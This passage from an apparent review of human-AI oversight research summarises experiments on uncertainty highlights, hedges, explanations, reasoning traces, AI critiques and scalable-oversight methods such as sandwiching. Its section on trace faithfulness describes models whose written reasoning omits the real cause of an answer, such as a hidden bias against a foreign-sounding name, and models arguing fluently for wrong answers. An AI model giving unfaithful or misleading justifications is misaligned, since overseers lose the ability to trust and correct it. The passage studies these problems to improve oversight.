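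The experiment made the model's error fairly easy to catch. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one on the last task. Low confidence therefore coincided with errors by design, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. Even so, more than four in ten people who saw highlights chose the wrong car. The experiment also had only one wrong answer to catch, which was the same for everybody. It used GPT-3 because token probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5.

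Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of highlights. They asked 30 programmers to finish three short Python programs that Codex had written with mistakes. Each programmer worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit. To find those tokens, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to repair the same code. Six of them worked on each program, and the researchers highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed.

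| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, and they were much more likely to change the highlighted code. The difference in tests passed was large, but with so few participants it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.145). Highlighting improbable tokens did not help on any measure.

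The two displays marked almost the same amount of code, 203 characters and 205, so the difference came from where the marks were. To mark that much code by probability, the researchers had to highlight every token with a probability below 0.694, including many above 0.5. But the highlights on likely edits were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already fixed these exact programs. They show how much well-placed marks can help, and a tool that had to predict edits in new code would do less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training such a tool on records of how programmers change suggested code.

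### Why the same idea succeeds and fails

The studies differ in how well the marks matched the errors and in how easily people could check a marked word:

| Study | What the display marked | Match with the errors | Way to check | Accuracy without and with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Improbable figures | Close, by design | Ask the tool again | 26%; 53% or 58% on the wrong answer |
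| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Likely edits | Close | Run the code | 38.3%; 50.0% (not significant) |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Improbable tokens | Poor | Run the code | 38.3%; 30.0% (not significant) |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Improbable words | Not measured | Links and web search | 65.7%; 64.8% |

Three of these four displays used token probabilities, so the source of the score alone doesn't explain the results. Spatharioti and colleagues colored only measurements. A car's length has one correct value and no synonyms, so an improbable figure is more likely to be an error than an improbable verb. Highlighting only numbers, dates and names would probably remove many false alarms in other kinds of text too, though none of these studies tested that.

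Whether a mark can point to the mistake also depends on the task. In the car experiment, the error was a single wrong figure, and many of the errors in the programs were single tokens. In the medical questions, the error was usually the conclusion, which two paragraphs of argument supported. Shading a few words in those paragraphs doesn't clearly show the reader where to look.

The cost of checking can be put into a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of marked items that are really wrong, *s* the chance that a check reveals the error, and *t* the time one check takes. The time spent for each error found is

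*t* / (*q* × *s*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the highlights mark real errors. If a check takes half a minute and reveals 90% of those errors, the overseer spends about 2 minutes for each error found. If it takes 3 minutes and reveals half of them, the overseer spends 24 minutes. The second case resembles the medical questions, which the researchers chose because search engines could not readily answer them. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the questions right. When checking is this slow and unreliable, ignoring the highlights may be sensible.

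### Highlights that people like

In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 IBM employees rated designs that colored a chatbot's response according to how well each part matched a source document. Each participant saw a question, a response with errors in it, and the source document, which contained the correct information. Some designs colored everything on a scale from red to green, some colored only the doubtful parts, and some added numerical scores. Each design had one version that scored whole phrases and another that scored single terms.

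In the experiment where participants ranked all the designs together, they significantly preferred the one that colored every phrase. Coloring every phrase also raised trust in the system, from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in one experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the other. It significantly raised ratings of how easy the response was to check in the first experiment but not in the second. Coloring every term raised those ratings in the first experiment but lowered them in the second, where the text had more terms to color.

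Do and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more errors. They also built the scores from the known truth, so the colors were far more reliable than a real tool's would be. They recommend such displays partly because the displays increase trust, but about half of the response in the first experiment was wrong, so it isn't clear that more trust was good.

The experiments did show a sign of better calibration. People who had rated the plain response as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colors, and people who had rated it as inaccurate trusted it more. This may partly be regression to the mean, since people who first give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next. The group whose trust fell was also small, with only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second.

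### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, which requires no new display. Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people and eight medical questions. Some participants answered without AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional search tool that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the tool's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong.

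People who saw the first-person hedges were still more accurate (72.8%) than those who saw the tool's answers without hedges (63.9%). Accuracy with the impersonal hedges was 67.9%, not significantly better than without hedges. People without any AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

The results for right and wrong answers help explain how a meaningless hedge could improve accuracy. For people without AI, "accepted" in this table means that they happened to give the same answer as the tool:

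| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people less ready to accept an answer but barely changed how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones, as would be expected if hedges were placed at random. But this group told them apart better than the group that saw no hedges, even on answers without a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models, and Kim and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

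People's reports about their sources are consistent with this explanation. About 93% of those without AI said they had based their answers on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw the tool's answers without hedges. People in the first-person group reported searching 34% of the time when the tool's answer was hedged and 23% of the time when it wasn't. The tool's answers seem to have replaced searching, and the hedges seem to have restored some of it. The benefit would therefore depend on people having the time and means to search.

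The comparison with people who had no AI also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the tool were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would be about 77% accurate without AI, 83% with unhedged answers and 86% with first-person hedges. They would be 90% accurate if they accepted every answer.

People who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to attribute the doubt to the tool's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the tool in future, which gives companies a reason not to add them. People who see random hedges every day might well learn to ignore them, but an experiment with eight questions can't test this.

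In a study of hedges that did carry information, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, using only the model's explanation. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own confidence scores were.

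The researchers then had the models write explanations worded to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Becoming more suspicious of every answer could not have produced the second improvement. But few of the participants knew the subjects, so they had little to rely on except the explanation. Longer explanations also raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate, so a long and careful-sounding answer can undo some of the effect of a hedge.

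### Several answers instead of a score

If a model gives different answers to the same question, a tool can show those answers to the overseer instead of reducing them to a number. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people, using only the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers, some of which correctly named the United Kingdom while others wrongly named Germany. They then answered three questions about the content.

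People thought less of the AI's ability when the passages contradicted each other. Those who read contradictory passages scored about the same on comprehension as those who read consistent ones, but after adjustment for how many passages were correct, contradictions were associated with higher scores. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, where some people went with the majority.

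Seeing contradictions seems to have made people more cautious about following the AI, but no better at judging when it was right. Of the 57 people whose first answer differed from one or more consistent passages, 54 switched to the AI's answer, at the same rate whether it was right or wrong. When three passages disagreed, 71% switched if the majority was right (27 of 38) and 69% if it was wrong (11 of 16). These numbers are small, and participants could not look anything up. Someone who can search might make better use of a disagreement, because it shows exactly which fact to check.

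A *prediction set* is a more formal way to show alternatives. The model gives a list of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In a common method called conformal prediction, a developer takes past cases with known answers and looks up the probability that the model gave to each right answer. If that probability was at least 0.08 in 90% of cases, the list for a new case includes every label with a probability of 0.08 or more. An easy case might produce one label and a hard case five, so a longer list indicates more uncertainty. The 90% is an average over cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones.

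*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomized experiment on lists of possible labels that get longer when the model is less certain. People were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The lists narrow a choice among many labels, which helps someone who can recognize the right answer but might not have thought of it. They are less useful to a rater who must decide whether a sentence is accurate. With only two possible labels, a list for a doubtful case would contain both "accurate" and "inaccurate", and the rater would still have to look up the fact.

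## Do explanations and reasoning traces help people judge an answer?

A confidence score can show an overseer that an answer is doubtful, but not what might be wrong with it. An explanation gives the overseer reasoning to examine, and flaws in that reasoning can help them spot a wrong answer even if they don't know the right one. Researchers first tested this idea on *classifiers*, models that sort cases into categories such as "positive" and "negative", and more recently on language models that write out their reasoning.

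### Feature charts and saliency maps

A *feature-importance chart* shows how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. With a simple model, the chart follows directly from the arithmetic. Suppose a model prices apartments by adding $350,000 for each bathroom, $1,000 for each square foot and a fixed amount. For a two-bathroom, 800-square-foot apartment, the chart would show $700,000 for bathrooms and $800,000 for size.

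Most modern models have no formula that short, so developers approximate one. A popular method called LIME takes a single input, such as a beer review, and makes many copies with random words missing. It runs the classifier on each copy and then fits a simple formula to the results:

positive score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is missing, and each *w* is that word's weight. In "ugly label, superb beer", "ugly" might have a weight of −0.15 and "superb" a weight of +0.40 (invented figures). A display can show the weights as bars or by tinting the words. The formula describes the classifier only for texts close to this one, and even for those it can be inaccurate.

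A *saliency map* does the same for an image, where the features are pixels. One common method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colors the pixels that affect it most. Another covers the image one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. On a chest X-ray, the result is a colored area over part of the lung. The radiologist still has to work out what the model responded to there, which could be a tumor or the edge of a rib.

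### Highlights on the words that mattered

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations in earlier studies had often brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but that the AI alone would have done better still. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people would gain little by copying the AI. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions.

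About 100 people worked in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw highlights on the words that counted most toward the recommended label, and others saw highlights for each label. For the law questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments, based partly on a test-preparation book.

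With only the recommendation and the confidence score, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Few experiments achieve complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone. Accuracy was 88% when highlights for the recommended label were added, and no explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

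The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and so learned early to discount the AI. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, and few overseers get that feedback.

Highlights can mislead readers who skim. If a review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, and the display highlights the praise, a hurried reader may miss the disappointment. Among participants whose comments the researchers analyzed, 9% mentioned using the explanations to skim the text, and only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

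The team also tried an adaptive display that highlighted words for both labels when the AI was unsure and for one label when it was confident. People agreed less often with recommendations the AI was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Someone who stops following the AI still has to find the right answer, and the AI's confident mistakes were still just as hard to notice. Replacing the computed highlights with phrases a researcher had picked by hand didn't raise accuracy either, although more people rated those explanations useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews).

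### A model with nothing hidden

LIME's highlights are approximations, so better explanations might have worked. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a pricing formula like the one above. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some saw all the formula's weights and others saw none.

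The crucial test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much in a home for one or two people. Anyone who can see the weights can see that the extra bathrooms inflate the price.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights nevertheless stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels (p < 0.001). Seeing the weights did help people predict the formula's output better than any other group when it used only two features. But they followed the formula no more closely on ordinary apartments, where everyone would have done better to copy it.

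In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing the odd mix of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less than people who didn't (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant among those who got the warning.

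Overload is a reasonable explanation, but the model in the fourth experiment used only two features, so people who could see its weights had few to take in. Alternatively, the arithmetic may have made the price look justified. That would be closer to the beer review result, where giving a reason for the answer made people more likely to accept it. In either case, the most effective aid in these experiments was the plain warning about the apartment, which did not explain the model at all.

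### Explanations for radiologists

Doctors may benefit more from explanations than online workers estimating prices, who have little training to apply to them. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with an AI that gave no explanation and 83.8% with one that explained its output (p = 0.010). Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on healthy patients and accuracy on diseased patients, which makes it a fairer measure than plain accuracy.

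Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that rate is the share of diseased X-rays they flagged, the whole gain came from healthy X-rays, with radiologists clearing about 77% of them when they had explanations and 68% when they didn't. These rates correspond to d′ values of about 2.05 and 1.77 (d′ measures how well they distinguished diseased from healthy X-rays). But radiologists could also produce this pattern by following a good AI more closely, so the gain alone doesn't prove that the explanations helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

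*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found that about half of physicians trusted the AI's false diagnoses, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Heatmaps, which are saliency maps laid over the image, led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the best format, a box around the suspicious area and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The ranking of the formats is uncertain because each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format.

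### Explanations that language models write

A chatbot usually supports its answer with a paragraph of facts, even when no one asks for one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how that paragraph affects readers. The study used two-choice questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

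Each of 308 people answered eight of these questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. The published rates are enough to calculate discrimination and criterion:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* |
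|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is expected because the questions were chosen because people's intuitions about them are misleading.

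Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. The criterion moved by 0.25, well beyond its margin of error of about 0.15, while the change in d′ was within its margin of about 0.3 (both margins treat the judgments as independent). Sources instead helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising d′ by 0.49 and barely moving the criterion. People also rated the quality of the chatbot's justification. Explanations scored 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so readers apparently couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one.

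Sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer provided was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. More careful people probably click more, so the links may explain only part of this difference. The links in the study were also all real and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist.

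If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, people who behaved the same way would be about 72% accurate with explanations and 69% with sources. A company that measured only accuracy would drop the sources, even though they helped people reject wrong answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

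Kim and colleagues propose highlighting such contradictions automatically, which seems worth trying because about seven in ten people missed or ignored a contradiction in a paragraph of under 180 words. But the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. People agreed with the answer only slightly less often when they saw a contradictory explanation than when they saw none (about 73%). The flawed explanations mostly failed to persuade people and did little to help them reject the answer.

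### Six ways to lay out the same reasoning

A reasoning trace divides an argument into steps, so a reader can look for the first faulty one. In the entrance-exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who read traces still accepted over half the wrong answers, but the problems were too hard for most of them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) used easier material in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* and asked whether the layout of the steps matters.

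They had GPT-5 solve school-level math problems, factual questions that required combining several passages, and logic puzzles. It solved each problem in six ways:

- *Direct answer*: the model receives the question with no request for reasoning.
- *Plain steps*: the prompt adds "Let's think step by step".
- *Majority vote*: the model solves the problem five times, and the most common answer wins.
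- *Plan-and-Solve*: it writes a plan, then carries the plan out.
- *Least-to-Most*: it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- *Buffer of Thoughts*: it retrieves a general template for that type of problem and fills it in.

The researchers kept only the problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140. They planted a single error in some of the traces, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Fifty students, recruited through announcements in university classes, each looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats. Only some of the six versions contained the error.

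| Format | False alarms on sound traces | Planted errors noticed | Right step named | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Majority vote | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
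| Least-to-Most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

(The "right step" column covers only flawed traces in which the student picked out a specific step. The other five students saw no difference in helpfulness.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain steps support checking best and that people prefer more elaborate formats that help them less. The counts support the first conclusion better than the second. Students who read plain steps found the faulty step in 21 of 22 judgments, compared with 12 of 21 for students who read a plan and its execution. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.004 on Fisher's exact test, treating the judgments as independent), although choosing the best of six formats for the comparison exaggerates the gap.

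The difference in false alarms is only three mistakes, 5 of 26 against 2 of 26, and could easily be chance (p is about 0.4). Students noticed nearly all the planted errors in every format. The d′ score, which combines false alarms and missed errors, was 2.8 for plain steps, 2.6 for Plan-and-Solve and 2.9 for the direct answer, each with a margin of more than ±1. So there is no sign that any layout made students better at telling flawed traces from sound ones. Layout did seem to affect whether they could locate the flaw, which matters more to someone who has to repair the answer than to a rater who only accepts or rejects it.

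The evidence that people prefer the wrong format is also weak, since Plan-and-Solve beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. The students were often right about which format suited a particular use. Sixteen of the 50 picked plain steps as the easiest format for detecting mistakes, more than picked any other. Thirteen picked Least-to-Most as the easiest for locating mistakes, and it came second on that measure.

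The students' responses about whether they would verify an answer are more worrying. On a five-point scale where 1 means "definitely verify", the direct answer scored 1.84 and Plan-and-Solve scored 2.64, the furthest from verifying. A tidy plan may make people less inclined to check, though these are stated intentions, not behavior.

Several features of the experiment limit how far the results apply. The researchers planted errors in only six traces for most formats and nine for the other two, so a single obvious or well-hidden error could shift a format's score considerably. Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts were the only formats with planted errors in the factual questions. Students could also spot a mistake by comparing a flawed version with a sound one. Finally, a planted error interrupts otherwise correct reasoning, whereas a model that makes its own mistake usually bases the rest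 of its argument on it.

### Reasoning written for the reader

Developers usually ask for step-by-step reasoning because it makes a model more accurate. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) redesigns the trace for the person who has to check it. Each step states its goal, the facts it relies on and its result, so a reader can verify it without remembering the others. Clicking a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can correct it there, and the model redoes only the rest.

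Eighty people recruited online used either this design or an ordinary trace to check the model's solutions to four math word problems, two of which were wrong. Those with the new design rated it easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43), and both differences were significant. But they were no better at judging the solutions, getting 62% right compared with 68% for people with the ordinary trace. When they did catch a mistake, their feedback led to a correct solution 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary-trace group.

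Neither of these differences is significant, and the second is based only on the people who recognized at least one mistake, 13 of 37 with the new design and 24 of 43 with the ordinary one. That gap is also just short of significance (p is about 0.06), but it is in the same direction as the others. Based on the standard errors, the true effect on accuracy is probably between a loss of 17 points and a gain of 5, so a large benefit is unlikely.

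Making each step self-contained tripled the length of the answers, from about 345 tokens to 1,089 with the model used in the experiment. Readers don't have to remember earlier steps, but they have more to read, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit.

The strongest evidence that written reasoning helps comes from specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with or without a language model's help. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2% over no help (p = 0.001) and by 7.2% over a diagnosis without an explanation (p = 0.040). It also improved accuracy by 9.7% over a comparison of several possible diagnoses (p = 0.004), so presenting alternatives is not always better than arguing for one answer.

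A radiologist can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, but a layperson judging a chemistry answer has no such check. That could explain why reasoning helped here and did so little elsewhere. Alternatively, the reasoning may simply have persuaded radiologists to accept more of the model's diagnoses, most of which may have been right. Telling these explanations apart would require separate results for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

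### Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest X-rays, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is *correct* if it is true, *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have any one of these without the others. Suppose a model answers that Marie Curie's 1911 prize was for chemistry, and adds that she won it for discovering radium and polonium. The explanation is correct and plausible, but it isn't faithful if the model was only repeating a sentence common in its training data.

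Nothing about how language models work guarantees that an explanation or reasoning trace is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A trace contains the tokens the model produced, but not the long calculation behind each one. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. The wording of the question or a partly memorized solution can also influence the answer, and the model may not mention either. An explanation written after the answer cannot have produced it.

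Researchers can test a trace by adding a misleading hint to the question, such as "my professor thinks it's B". If the model switches to B but its trace gives only mathematical reasons, the trace has left out the real cause. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented how they reached their answers, so they treat a trace as a display for the reader and don't assume it records the model's reasoning.

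The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how easily a model can produce an argument for an answer it didn't reach. The researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It produced an argument each time, and participants rated the two sets as equally good. Yet nine of the 16 ChatGPT users interviewed for the same paper thought its explanations were a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. The three who most firmly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models.

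An unfaithful trace can still help people check whether an answer is right. A proof is valid if every step follows, however the model found it, so a reader who can verify the steps doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. Faithfulness also isn't enough to make an explanation useful. The weights shown in the apartment formula were the whole model, but people who saw them corrected its worst mistake less often than people who didn't.

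Faithfulness matters more when the overseer wants to know whether a model works for the right reasons. Bansal and colleagues describe a medical model whose structure doctors could inspect. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and the doctors recognized the pattern as spurious. A chatbot's written justification may not show how the model reached its answer. If a model rejects a job applicant because of a foreign-sounding name but writes only about missing experience, a recruiter can confirm every statement in the trace and still not discover the real reason.

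## Do AI critiques and debates help human raters?

An explanation usually supports the model's answer, so an overseer who can't judge the explanation tends to accept both. A critique gives reasons against the answer, and a debate gives a case for each side. Both ideas come from research on scalable oversight, where the overseer knows less than the model. They depend on people being able to recognize a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they could not have found it themselves.

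### Testing oversight when the model knows more

Researchers can't tell whether a method of overseeing a model worked unless someone can check the model's answers. To get around this problem, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts or their writing, and the experts then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

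Most experiments simplify this design by using questions with known answers in place of the experts. Many also create the knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judges or giving them too little time to read it. Such experiments are easy to score, but the judges lack information rather than skill. A quotation can supply a missing fact, but it is much less help to someone who can't follow the reasoning.

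### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

Raters found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries when they had the critiques and 54% when they didn't. The critiques may simply have made them fussier, so the study also used misleading summaries that people had written, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure.

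The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the raters' criticisms valid when raters saw the AI critiques and 73% when they didn't. Raters made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with the critiques and 0.62 without, which implies about 0.39 and 0.23 invalid ones. So with the critiques, raters reported more real flaws and more false ones, in nearly the same proportion. This helps if the aim is to miss fewer flaws. But every misleading summary contained a flaw, so this test can't show how often the critiques would turn a rater against a good summary.

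In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticize computer code, partly using programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

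Finding as many real bugs as the critic alone, but with fewer false alarms, shows better discrimination. A programmer can check a reported bug by reading the line or running the code, which is much easier than searching the whole program. The researchers could also adjust CriticGPT to report more or fewer problems, which is like moving its criterion, so the number of bugs it finds means little unless we also know how many it invents.

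### Questioning an unreliable model

An overseer can also question the model directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun, et al., 2022) tested this with a chatbot that was often wrong. One group answered four-choice exam questions on specialized subjects. The other group answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story.

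| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better on both tasks than people alone or the model alone. Each figure for people comes from only four participants, because the researchers excluded one person from each group of five. Without the model, those two people scored 84% and 89%, well above the model's own scores, so they didn't fit the sandwiching design. But excluding them also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

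Participants learned the right answer after every question, which few real overseers do. They also became too confident on the exam questions, where their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers by confidence, answers at the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues describe how participants cross-examined the model, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the transcripts, raises doubts about how much this helped. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and the same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest that people often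 just answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

The transcripts can't prove this, because harder questions would lead to longer conversations anyway. But a simple calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people knew the answer to a share *k* of the exam questions and guessed among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy would be

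*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572

so *k* is 0.43. If they answered those questions themselves and copied the model's direct answer on the others, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%.

This assumes that people could tell exactly which answers they knew, and that the model was equally accurate on the questions they didn't know. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, below participants' actual accuracy of 76.8%. The difference may have come from checking, since participants could ask the model for a quotation and find it in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages on that task.

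If people gain only by contributing answers that the model lacks, the benefit will shrink as models learn more. Contributing such answers also doesn't require anyone to recognize a mistake in the model's reasoning.

### When the overseer has little to add

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, chosen so that most people would not know the answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants answered 55% correctly before they got any help. The participants then questioned GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. A tutorial told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them the cross-examination methods from Bowman's study.

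Participants' accuracy rose to 71%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. According to the published figures, they were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but failed to give the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. In effect, they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6.

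Participants caught the model's mistake in only 40 of the 72 successes, or about a fifth of its 192 wrong answers. They did so by noticing contradictions or working out the answer from the model's replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In the other 12, participants entered the opposite of what they meant, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful.

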